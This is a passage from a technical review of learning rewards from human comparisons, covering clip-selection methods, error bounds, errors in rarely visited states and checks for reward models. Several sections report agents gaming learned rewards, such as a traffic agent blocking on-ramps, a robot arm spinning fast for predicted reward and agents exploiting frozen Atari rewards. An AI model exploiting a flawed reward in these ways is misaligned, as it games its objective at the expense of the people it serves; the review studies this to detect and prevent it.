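| Walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 611 | 803 | 949 |
| Walker, running | 100 | 234 | 400 | 468 | 832 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 431 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Unlocking a door | 2,000 | 74 | 51 | 80 | 100 |
| Opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58 | 47 | 65 | 92 |
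| Opening a door | 3,000 | 80 | 50 | 84 | 100 |

QPA outperformed both other methods on all nine tasks, which would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The size of the gain is much less certain because the runs varied widely. On the quadruped walking task, QPA was 179 points ahead of PEBBLE, but each method had a standard deviation of about 300. On the door-unlocking task, QPA was ahead by 6 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 38.

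QPA makes several changes at once, so the table doesn't show how much the choice of clips contributed. To test this, Hu and colleagues added only the recent-clip selection to PEBBLE, which considerably improved its scores on the two Walker tasks and on Cheetah. They also gave 100 answers themselves on the Cheetah task, and QPA again did better than PEBBLE. The robot moved more naturally when trained on these answers than on simulated ones. The simulated labeller counted only forward speed, so it rated a robot sliding along on its back above one standing still.

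Misalignment can't be the whole explanation. Hu and colleagues say that on-policy methods don't have this problem, and the 2017 experiments used on-policy algorithms. The 2018 Atari agents did learn from stored experience, but Ibarz and colleagues took the clips for comparison from each new round of trajectories. In both cases the comparisons already covered recent behaviour, but choosing clips by disagreement did no better overall than choosing them at random. Perhaps the spread between a few small networks is a poor guide to which comparisons are worth asking for.

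Hu and colleagues also tested whether it helps to use some questions to cover a wider range of behaviour. When they drew 20% or 50% of the questions from the whole store, performance on the locomotion tasks got worse. They take this as evidence that exploring through questions wastes feedback. But the store contains only what the agent has already done, so the result is evidence against going back to old behaviour. The experiment doesn't test whether people should judge states that only a better policy would reach. Performance also fell when they removed the learning algorithm's built-in incentive to vary its actions, so the agent's own exploration remained important.

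### The error bound and what it leaves out

Feng and colleagues argue for asking about current behaviour on the grounds that better predictions elsewhere can't improve the next policy gradient update.

Hu and colleagues make a related argument with a bound on the agent's errors. It uses three quantities:

- ε is the average error of the learned reward, over the states and actions that the current policy visits.
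- α is the average error, over the same states and actions, in the agent's estimate of how much learned reward it will collect in future.
- γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 by which the agent multiplies future rewards for each step of delay.

The agent uses its estimate of future learned reward as if it were an estimate of future true reward. According to the bound, the average error that results is at most

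ε/(1−γ) + α

The experiments used γ = 0.99, so 1/(1−γ) was 100. An average error of 0.01 in the reward per step could therefore add up to an error of 1 in the estimate of future reward.

The proof adds up the reward error over successive steps. The error in the value of an action is at most the reward error at this step plus γ times the error in value at the next step. Hu and colleagues then treat the average error at the next step as if it equaled the average over all the states the policy visits. Repeating this gives ε + γε + γ²ε and so on, which adds up to ε/(1−γ).

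The bound holds if the visitation distribution stays the same when the agent takes one more step, as it would for a robot that has been walking steadily for a long time. It also holds for a plain count of visits over complete episodes. But Hu and colleagues don't state either condition, and theorists often use a visitation distribution that gives less weight to later steps, for which the bound can fail. For example, suppose an agent enters a new state at every step and the learned reward is wrong only in the 200th. If γ is 0.99 and α is zero, the average error in value is twice as large as the formula allows.

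A bigger limitation is that the bound, even when it holds, covers only the current policy. Suppose the current policy takes a certain action once in every 1,000 steps, and the reward model overrates this action by 10 points. This adds only 0.01 to ε. Training will make the action more common because its predicted reward is high, and a policy that took it at every step would have an average reward error of 10. A person who saw clips of the new policy could correct the mistake, but the bound doesn't limit how far the policy can go wrong before that happens. Hu and colleagues present the bound as an intuitive explanation of their method, not as a tight guarantee. The same caution applies to the argument about policy gradients, which considers one update at a time.

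### Asking what would settle the choice of policy

Christiano and colleagues say it would be better to choose questions by their expected value of information, which is how much the answer is expected to improve the agent's performance. A question can have no value in this sense even if the reward models predict different answers, because the agent might act the same way whatever the answer is.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot can make only four moves and doesn't know which foods the person likes, but it can ask for a rating of each. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be the best. Both pass the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A program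 designed to learn the whole reward would ask about all four foods.

The same reasoning works for larger problems. A policy's expected total reward is the sum, over all states, of how often the policy visits the state multiplied by the reward there. When we subtract one policy's total from another's, any state that both visit equally often cancels out, so questions about that state can't help us choose between the two policies.

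The method, called IDRL, goes through these steps:

1. Draw several reward functions that are plausible given the answers so far, and train a policy for each.
2. Find the two policies whose difference in total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer should reduce this uncertainty the most.
4. Update the reward model and repeat.

Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated single clips from a separate exploration policy that covered the whole corridor. After 20 ratings, they measured how far the trained policy fell short of one trained on the true reward. For Swimmer, a snake-like robot, the shortfall was 2.4 with IDRL and 11.8 with random questions. For Ant, the shortfalls were 2.2 and 15. A rule that aimed to reduce uncertainty about the reward everywhere did no better than random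 questions, with shortfalls of 13.3 for Swimmer and 17.2 for Ant.

In these tests, IDRL first chose clips near the starting position, then clips further along the corridor as the policy improved. Its questions therefore stayed relevant to the policy, even though the available clips covered much more than the policy's own behaviour. This suggests that a pool of off-policy clips isn't harmful in itself, provided that the program can select the relevant ones.

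The advantage was less consistent when Lindner and colleagues used deep networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons, a setting close to that of 2017. On average over eight robotics tasks, agents learned good policies significantly faster with IDRL. IDRL clearly helped on Hopper, made little difference on Walker, and did worse than random choice on Half-Cheetah. In these experiments, the pool included clips from three extra policies, each trained for a different plausible reward. Leaving those clips out usually made the results worse, but it improved them on Swimmer. Lindner and colleagues think much of the variation came from which clips were in the pool.

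Training the extra policies also made IDRL about four times as slow, taking 80 hours on one graphics processor instead of 20. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much each answer costs. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. At those prices, quadrupling the computing would add $75, about twice the cost of all the labels. The extra computing would be easier to justify if the labels had to come from highly paid experts, such as surgeons.

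Choosing questions carefully is easier when the reward has only a few parts. In the user study for *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the reward for a coffee-carrying task had four parts: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from a laptop, and stay away from a person. The program could update its estimate of the reward after every answer and adapt the next question, and each participant answered only 10 questions per task. Updating after every answer is much harder with a deep network that scores video frames.

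Lindner and colleagues found that IDRL led to better policies without necessarily giving a more accurate reward model overall, and they warn that it may not be the best way to learn a reward that generalises to other environments. The food-collecting robot, for example, never requests feedback about the pear, so it would not have learned whether to collect the pear if someone later moved it within reach.

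### Newer rules, and tests with people

Recent methods combine several of these ideas. Feng and colleagues score every stored trajectory by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, and draw clips mostly from those with high scores. An old trajectory can therefore still provide clips if the current policy would act the same way, whereas QPA would discard it because of its age. Their method then drops every pair for which all three reward models predict the same winner, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest prediction. For the predictions 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the gap is 0.8.

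The last step removes near-duplicates. For each remaining pair, the program lists the difference in predicted reward between the two clips at each step, then groups pairs with similar lists. A person then judges one pair from each group. Feng and colleagues compare predicted rewards instead of the robot's positions because there are many ways to fail, and judging failures that look different but are equally bad would provide little information.

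With simulated answers, DUO did better than PEBBLE, SURF, QPA and two other methods on most of the seven robotics tasks. It did slightly worse than QPA on Cheetah. On the door-opening task, all the methods eventually reached a similar level, though DUO needed only about 2,760 questions. Removing any of DUO's three parts made its results worse. When the simulated labeller sometimes gave wrong answers, QPA did slightly better than DUO on the quadruped walking task.

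*SENIOR* (2025) instead tries to improve the pool of clips by giving the agent extra reward for reaching states that it has seldom visited and that people seem to prefer. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, pair items with similar results, as a Swiss chess tournament does with players, and favour the pairs predicted to be most informative. When there were few labels, this significantly outperformed random pairing.

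Tests with real people are fewer and less conclusive. Feng and colleagues asked one person, who already knew the task, to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The person answered 150 questions for each method. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all 10 trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand up. The difference is large, but the test included only one person and one trained robot per method.

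*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) offers weaker support for choosing clips by disagreement. The researchers compared this with choosing at random on 12 tasks from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour. With simulated answers, their own method did at least as well as its rivals on most tasks when it chose by disagreement, but it did so badly on two that its average was worse than when it chose at random. Choosing clips from a fixed dataset is a separate problem, which methods such as OPRIDE address.

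They then used labels that other researchers had crowd-sourced. None of the methods they tested did better with active selection than with random choice, and none predicted people's answers well. The researchers think this is because the labels came from many people who wanted different things. Two reward models may disagree about a pair because people do, and in that case one more answer won't resolve the disagreement. The experiment measured only how well the reward models predicted answers, so we don't know whether an agent trained with those models would have behaved differently. Still, anyone who wants to use a more elaborate rule should first check that it beats random pairs of recent clips, using answers from the people who will do the labelling.

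## Why the learned reward is unreliable in states the agent rarely visits

A reward model can predict people's preferences well and still be badly wrong about states the agent rarely visits. The labelled clips seldom include those states, so errors there barely change the model's average accuracy. Training the agent on the learned reward then draws it towards states that the model overrates.

### Few labels or none

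If a person makes 700 comparisons, each between two 25-step clips, the clips contain 700 × 2 × 25 = 35,000 steps. A state that the agent enters once in every 100,000 steps should appear in them 0.35 times on average. If each step were an independent draw, there would be a 70% chance that no clip showed the state.

This example combines the number of comparisons from the 2017 robotics tasks with the clip length from the Atari games. For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues used 5,500 comparisons, or 275,000 steps, in which the same state would appear about three times. But the agent trained for 50 million steps, so it would enter the state about 500 times and receive a predicted reward each time. The three appearances would reveal little about the state's own reward, because each answer concerns the total for a whole clip. The prediction for this state therefore depends mostly on what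 the network has learned about similar-looking states.

States can also become rare because the agent has improved. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) varied how long a simulated Half-Cheetah trained between rounds of comparisons, while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With 8 million training steps in total, the clips came mostly from behaviour with high true reward. With 1 million, they covered good and bad behaviour much more evenly. New agents did worse when trained on the reward models from the longer runs. The researchers suspect that these models had overfitted to good behaviour and gave poor guidance to an untrained agent.

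### How a low average hides a large error

Suppose the agent spends 99% of its time in one region, where the reward model is wrong by 0.02 per step on average, and 1% in another, where it is wrong by 2.0. The average error is

0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 2.0 = 0.04

Now suppose a new policy spends 10% of its time in the first region and 90% in the second. The reward model is the same, but its average error is now

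0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 2.0 = 1.8

A test on held-out clips from the old policy would have missed this, because those clips also come almost entirely from the first region.

We can limit the damage if we know how much more often the new policy visits each state. Let e be the size of the error in a state, and let d_old and d_new be the shares of time that the two policies spend there. The new average error is the sum of d_new × e over all states, which we can rewrite as the sum of (d_new / d_old) × d_old × e. If C is the largest value of the ratio d_new / d_old, then

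new average error ≤ C × old average error

In the example, the ratio is 0.90 / 0.01 = 90 in the second region and about 0.1 in the first, so C is 90. The bound is 90 × 0.04 = 3.6, twice the actual error of 1.8. The bound would equal the actual error if all the error were in the region with the largest ratio. If the new policy enters a state that the old one never visited, C is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Hu and colleagues' bound on value errors omits this ratio because their bound covers only the current policy.

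The same reasoning limits how much true reward an agent can lose by training on the learned reward. Call the old average error ε. The learned reward can underrate the best policy by at most C_best × ε per step, and overrate the policy that the agent ends up with by at most C_agent × ε. If training has worked, the agent's policy has at least as much predicted reward as the best one. Its true reward per step therefore falls short of the best by at most

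ε × (C_best + C_agent)

Theorists call this shortfall the regret of a policy.

Low error on the labelled data guarantees a good policy only if the data cover every state well enough. If each state the agent could reach makes up at least 1% of the data, the policy can visit a state at most 100 times as often as it appears in the data. An average error of 0.0001 then limits the policy's shortfall to 0.02 per step. With a million possible states, the same guarantee would require an average error of 0.00000001, even if the data were spread evenly across them. And unless the average error is zero, the learned reward could still be disastrously wrong in states that are rare enough in the data to barely affect that average.

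Rare states also weaken guarantees for agents that start from expert demonstrations and then learn from comparisons. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) gives a bound on the regret of such an agent. One term in the bound is proportional to 1/√(nγ), where n is the number of demonstrations and γ is the probability of the rarest state that the expert visits. If γ falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, the agent needs 100 times as many demonstrations to keep this term the same.

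### Covering every step is not always enough

Comparisons of long stretches of behaviour need still better coverage. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) proved that a fixed set of comparisons between whole trajectories can contain every step the best policy would take and still be insufficient to find a good policy, however many comparisons there are.

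A simplified jump for Hopper shows how the learned reward can be unreliable for behavior missing from the data. The take-off is strong or weak, and the body is then tucked or straight. In the data, a strong take-off always comes with a straight body and a weak one with a tuck, and people rate the two jumps as equally good. These ratings fit a reward that gives 1 point each for a strong take-off and a tuck, but they also fit one that gives 1 point each for a weak take-off and a straight body. Both observed jumps are worth 1 point under either reward, so no number of comparisons between them can show which reward is right. A strong take-off with a tuck, however, would be worth 2 points under the first and 0 under the second. Comparing separate clips of the take-off and the body position would settle it, which is another advantage of short clips.

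For whole trajectories, the largest visitation ratio can be the single-step ratio raised to the power of the number of steps. If the right choice at each of 20 steps is twice as likely under the best policy as in the data, the ratio for the whole trajectory is 2²⁰, or about a million. The number of comparisons that guarantees a good policy with Zhan and colleagues' method can grow in proportion to this ratio. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on the same kind of coverage and concludes that learning from a fixed set of comparisons is strictly harder than learning from a fixed set of rewards.

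### Training finds the overestimates

The agent goes where the predicted reward is highest, so errors in rare states do more harm than they would if it entered those states at random. Suppose 1,000 rare states have the same true reward, and the reward model's errors in them follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The model is right on average, but we should expect its largest overestimate to be about 3.2. Among 1,000 well-covered states with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would be only 0.32. The state with the highest predicted reward is therefore likely to be one that the training data barely covers.

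McKinney and colleagues found such false peaks in a small world with two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent received reward for staying in the inner room and mostly stayed there, which left few labels for the outer room. Some reward networks gave spuriously high rewards, which the researchers call "reward delusions", to states in the outer room. If a false peak is higher than every reward in the familiar room, an agent trained on that network can end up at the peak. Averaging the predictions of five networks lowered the peaks.

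Training can strongly favour behaviour that the reward model overrates. Language models are usually trained with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the resulting change as an exponential tilting of that policy. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(predicted reward / β), where β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If β is 0.5 and the model overrates a response by 2 points, the probability of that response relative to equally good, correctly rated ones rises by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

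Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in terms of this shift. Their definition assumes a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward in the states and actions a base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs if training on the proxy produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. In all five test environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward at first, but training on it made the true reward much worse. The table gives medians over five runs.

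| Environment | Base policy | Trained on proxy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In the traffic simulation, the true reward was based on total commuting time and the proxy was average speed. The agent controlled a few self-driving cars and used them to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. Human drivers rarely stop on an on-ramp for long, so the correlation between the proxy and the true reward in normal traffic did not reveal this problem. The chatbot's proxy was the only one that was a reward model learned from human preferences, and its true reward was a larger reward model.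 The other results show that the problem also occurs when the proxy is not learned from comparisons.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward. If r is the correlation under the base policy, and we measure each reward in standard deviations under that policy, then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

χ² (chi-squared) is the average visitation ratio under the new policy, minus 1. In the example with two regions, it is about 80. If r is 0.9, the proxy reward must then rise by more than 3.9 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement. For a policy that spent only 2% of its time in the second region, the required rise would be about 0.04 standard deviations. The theorem does not apply if the new policy enters states that the base policy never visits. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking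 with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on the same definition.

### Underestimates last longer than overestimates

If people keep comparing clips during training, they can correct an overestimated reward. The agent goes to the overrated state, a person sees clips of it, and training on that person's answers lowers the predicted reward. However, the agent has to visit the state first, which does little harm in a simulator but may be unacceptable for a robot working near people.

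An underestimated reward is harder to correct than an overestimated one because the agent avoids the state. Suppose Hopper's first attempts at a flip all end in a crash, and the reward model learns to give a low reward to being upside down. The robot may then stop rotating, so nobody sees a good landing and the low reward remains.

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved a version of this in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, for a simpler problem in which an experimenter repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average results, such as treatments in a clinical trial. They assumed that a better record never makes an option less likely to be chosen, and that when an option isn't chosen, its results don't affect the choice among the others. Under these conditions, the recorded average for each option is too low in expectation, unless the option's results don't affect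 how often it is chosen.

For example, suppose two options each pay 1 or 0 with equal probability. The experimenter tries both once, then repeats the one that did better, or the first option if they tied. There are four equally likely outcomes for the first option:

- In two of them it pays 1, so it gets a second try, which brings its expected average down to 0.75.
- In one of them both options pay 0, so it gets a second try, which brings its expected average up to 0.25.
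- In one of them it pays 0 and the other option pays 1, so it gets no second try and its average stays at 0.

The mean of these is 0.4375, below the true average of 0.5. Bad luck can prevent the try that would have corrected it, while good luck tends to even out because it leads to more tries.

A reward model differs from this because it generalises, so an answer about one state can change its prediction for another state that the agent never visits. The theorem therefore supports the direction of the argument but doesn't establish the size of the effect in a neural network.

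Correcting overestimates also depends on people continuing to compare the agent's behavior. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of moves. They concluded that people need to give feedback throughout training.

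Exploration noise weakens the asymmetry, but mainly near the agent's usual behaviour. Suppose the agent picks one of five actions at random 10% of the time. It takes each action at least 2% of the time in every state it visits, so people will eventually see an underrated action and can correct the model. If reaching a state requires four underrated actions in a row, the agent may take all four only 0.02⁴ of the time, or about once in 6 million attempts, and a person would still have to be shown that moment. Nie and colleagues prove that the bias they study also remains when the experimenter sometimes chooses at random. In their simulations, the bias was less severe under a rule that favours options with few tries.

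Christiano and colleagues used an entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping the choice of actions varied. For the robots, it was the only setting they adjusted in the learning algorithm, TRPO, because TRPO may explore too little when the reward keeps changing. Varied actions also help the agent find states that the learned reward overrates sooner.

### Features that always occur together

Some errors remain even when labels are plentiful, because two features always occur together in the clips. Reddy and colleagues illustrate this with the trolley problem, in which a driver can divert a train to save several people but would then harm one person on the other track. Suppose that in every training example, either one track is empty or the train is already heading for the smaller group. A rule to minimise harm and a rule never to divert the train towards anyone then lead to the same actions.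 They differ only when there are more people on the current track and the other isn't empty, so we can't tell from these examples which rule the person labelling them follows.

A similar confusion can occur in the policy itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of the video game CoinRun, in which the coin is always on the right during training. Agents can learn to run to the right instead of fetching the coin, even though their reward is correct. A reward model that learned the same confusion from comparisons would pass it on to every agent trained on its rewards.

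*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022) tested how much damage such confusion can do in three simulated tasks: a robot arm reaching for a target, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch on a person's arm. To collect varied behaviour, the researchers trained an expert on the true reward and replaced between none and all of its actions with random ones. They compared all pairs of 324 trajectories, for a total of 52,326 comparisons with perfect labels. The data therefore came from a degraded expert, not from the agent in training. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and averaged the results over three runs.

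| Task | Test accuracy | Agent trained on | Predicted reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | true reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | true reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | true reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

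The reward models predicted the test comparisons well, but the agents trained with these models performed badly. Each of these agents also scored higher on the learned reward than the successful agent did, so poor reinforcement learning did not cause the failures.

In the reaching task, the agent folded its arm and spun very fast. High joint speed was associated with slightly higher reward in the training data, so the model gave speed a small positive weight. This did little harm at the speeds in the data but gave very fast spinning a very high predicted reward. In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face in the training data. The model learned to reward a lower signed distance to the mouth, which is negative behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

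Increasing the number of comparisons of the same kind from 780 to 52,326 raised success from 6% to 60% in feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in reaching and from 0% to 1% in scratching. A larger reward network was closer than a smaller one to the true reward in the states from the comparisons (a distance of 0.21 compared with 0.23, where 0 means equivalent), but further from it in the states that the trained agents visited (0.71 compared with 0.60).

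Accuracy on held-out comparisons also poorly predicted which reward model would produce a better agent. When a simulated labeller made random mistakes in just under 3% of its answers, test accuracy stayed as high as with perfect labels, but the agents performed much worse. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on validation data produced worse agents than others with 98.5%.

Some of these failures have causes other than rare states. In the feeding task, the agent succeeded only 4% of the time when the reward model had no information about the food. An agent with the same missing information succeeded 99% of the time when it trained on the true reward. In the scratching task, the reward model had all the information it needed but didn't learn to identify a scratch. Adding an input that showed whether the robot had just scratched the itch greatly improved the results. The method did better on Half-Cheetah,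 where the reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. With at least 7,140 comparisons, the learned reward was no longer clearly higher for the worse agent.

Reward models for language models can make similar errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model may learn to treat an answer's length as a sign of quality, and that high accuracy on held-out preferences can hide systematic failure on some kinds of prompt. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that adding more labels on the original policy's outputs does not make the fitted reward model converge to the right one for the updated policy.

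Fresh comparisons should help separate such features, because they show what the agent does when it exploits the wrong one. Tien and colleagues tried this in a preliminary experiment. In each of 50 rounds, they took 10 trajectories from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the original data, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. The agent still performed badly, even though the reward model continued to predict the test comparisons well.

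## Testing a reward model beyond the policy that produced its data

Researchers usually test a reward model by holding back some of the comparisons and counting how many it predicts correctly. The held-out comparisons come from the same runs as those used for fitting, so this tests only whether the model can rank familiar behaviour. Tien and colleagues trained robots that failed even though the reward models predicted more than 90% of held-out comparisons correctly.

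A poor fit can also be harmless. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model's loss on the racing game Enduro was more than four times the lowest possible value, apparently the worst fit of their nine Atari games. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so two nearly identical clips can differ by a point, and the simulated labeller then prefers one of them. The reward model never learned these fine distinctions, but it did learn that crashes are bad, and the agent easily beat the human demonstrator.

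Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of training in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. They trained each of four small language models with 13 reward models, running each combination three times, and used a separate reward model as a stand-in for the true reward. The correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation of 0.37. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that benchmark accuracy may mislead when the current policy's outputs differ from the benchmark's.

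Results from robotics are more encouraging. *RoboReward* (2026) reports a strong correlation between accuracy on held-out trajectories and the success of agents trained in a simulated manipulation benchmark. In *Robometer* (2026), reward models that scored better in evaluation also produced better policies on two new tasks. That evaluation used successful and failed attempts at tasks absent from the training data, which may be why it predicted policy performance better than comparisons held back from the same runs.

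### Five further checks

The table lists five checks, roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it needs | Sign of a bad reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plot learned against true reward | Stored runs | Points scattered away from a rising line |
| Score a good run with the learned reward | A demonstration or trusted policy | The trained agent behaves worse but scores higher |
| Measure errors by kind of state | Good, neutral and unsafe examples | Unsafe states score above neutral ones |
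| Change the starting state | New runs of the agent | True reward falls but predicted reward stays high |
| Freeze the reward and train a new agent | Several full training runs | Predicted reward rises as true reward falls |

Comparisons can't determine a reward's scale or zero point, so a perfect learned reward plotted against the true one would give a straight rising line. Ibarz and colleagues plotted total learned reward against total true reward over stretches of 25 steps, the length of a clip, and over 1,000 steps. With simulated answers, the two matched fairly well in most games, especially over the longer stretches. With human answers on Qbert, the reward model didn't capture small differences over 25 steps, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, but this mattered little over 1,000 steps.

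The human-trained rewards matched the score poorly on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, partly because the people giving feedback wanted something other than a high score. On Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than scoring, so the agent could sometimes gain reward by letting the ball past and getting an easy hit after the restart. On Montezuma's Revenge, they penalised dying, which doesn't lower the score, and the agent became passive.

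Both lengths are necessary because an agent can exploit a reward that comes at slightly the wrong time. Suppose a game gives 100 points for picking up a key, but the reward model rewards the approach instead. The totals over 1,000 steps will match as long as the agent always then takes the key. But another agent could step back and forth in front of the key, collecting predicted reward each time without scoring. Comparing totals over 25 steps would reveal the mismatch even in the first agent's runs, because some stretches would contain the approach but not the pickup.

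The highest predicted rewards are worth checking separately. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that average rewards on held-out data hide disagreements at the top of the range, which affect training most. When a task has no true reward to plot, a person can at least watch the clips that the model rates highest.

If an agent performs badly, either the learned reward is wrong or the agent has failed to maximise it. We can find out which by using the learned reward to score both that agent and a successful one. If the successful agent scores higher, the learning algorithm is at fault, but if it scores lower, as in Tien and colleagues' experiments, the reward is wrong. If no successful agent exists, we can score a good demonstration instead.

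When the reward model's inputs are a short list of measurements, we can also check how the predicted reward changes with each one. For a robot arm meant to reach a target, Tien and colleagues found that the predicted reward increased with joint speed and with the arm's distance from the target along one axis. Removing the inputs that did not affect the true reward greatly improved the results.

### Errors in unsafe states and from new starting points

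For Hopper's backflip, the good, neutral and unsafe states might be landing cleanly, standing still and landing on its head. Before measuring the errors, the tester has to rescale the learned reward to match the true reward, for example by fitting a multiplier and a constant in familiar states.

Suppose the true rewards are 1 for a clean landing, 0 for standing and −1 for landing on the head, and the rescaled predictions are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5. If unsafe states make up 1% of the test set, the average size of the error is

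0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1.5 = 0.114

This is barely higher than the 0.1 we would get without any unsafe states. The model correctly ranks clean landings highest, but it also ranks landing on the head above standing still. A robot that hasn't yet learned to land would therefore earn more predicted reward by falling on its head than by staying on its foot.

An agent avoids good states that the reward model underrates, so the tester has to supply examples of good behaviour as well as bad. Demonstrations and recorded accidents can provide these, and a simulator can often place the robot directly in the required state. If there is no true reward, people can compare good, neutral and unsafe clips with one another, and the tester can report accuracy separately for each pair of groups.

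Changing the starting state is another way to reach unfamiliar states, and Reddy and colleagues used it in a navigation task. If Hopper always started upright in training, the tester could start it tilted or in mid-air and run the existing policy from there. If the true reward falls but the predicted reward stays high, the reward model is wrong about the new states. If both fall, the model correctly predicts a lower reward for the bad outcome, and the policy may not have learned to recover.

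### Stopping the comparisons early

These checks all examine the reward model without training an agent on it. Christiano and colleagues did train agents on it in the 2017 experiment mentioned in the previous section, where they collected comparisons only at the start of training. As in their test of random clip choice, they used simulated answers and averaged the results over five runs for each robotics task and three for each Atari game.

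Agents trained with a reward model fitted only to early behaviour performed poorly. Christiano and colleagues explain that the distribution of states an agent visits changes during training, so such a model captures only part of the true reward. For instance, the Pong agent sometimes played endless rallies, in which it avoided losing points but did not score. A new Pong agent loses almost every point, so the early clips probably contained many lost points and very few won ones. A reward that only penalised losing points would fit those clips well, and an endless rally would incur no penalty.

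Held-out comparisons from the same early clips would probably not have revealed the problem, because they would also have contained very few won points. The experiment averaged the standard ensemble of three reward models, and the problem still occurred. Three runs are too few to tell how often a Pong agent would end up this way.

### Frozen rewards in Atari

Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models trained on much better data. Each model had learned from 6,800 comparisons, 500 from the initial policy and 6,300 from the next 50 million training steps. For each of the nine games, they took the reward model from the most successful of three runs, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

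The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing reward model, even though having a finished reward model from the first step should have made learning easier. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where they found loopholes in the frozen reward, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score collapsed.

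The researchers had added these three games because they are hard to explore. Points are so rare in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye that many pairs of clips end in a tie, which gives the reward model less to learn from. The plot for Montezuma's Revenge had still looked good with simulated answers, but it covered only the trained agent's behaviour, so it could not reveal loopholes that this agent never used.

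Forgetting is an unlikely explanation, because the reward models kept training on every comparison collected so far. The 2017 Atari reward models, by contrast, trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so a frozen one might also have lost earlier corrections. Anyone who plans to reuse a reward model should therefore keep the old comparisons.

When the comparisons continued, Ibarz and colleagues saw no lasting exploitation of the reward model. The game score sometimes fell while the predicted reward rose, especially when the labels contained mistakes, but this was temporary because new labels corrected an exploit once it became common. The simulated labeller provided labels every 100,000 steps, while people provided them about every six hours, or roughly every 1.2 million steps, so an exploit could continue for longer before anyone judged it.

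This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help in Atari, but they may not help elsewhere. In Tien and colleagues' preliminary experiment, for example, the agent still failed despite fresh comparisons. Fresh comparisons can correct an exploit only if it appears in the clips and the person recognises it as bad.

### Better agents, worse rewards

McKinney and colleagues studied what makes a reward fail this test. On Half-Cheetah, they collected 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips in 50 rounds, choosing the pairs at random. They varied only the agent's total training, from 1 million to 8 million steps, so the agent trained for about 20,000 steps between rounds in the shortest runs and 160,000 in the longest.

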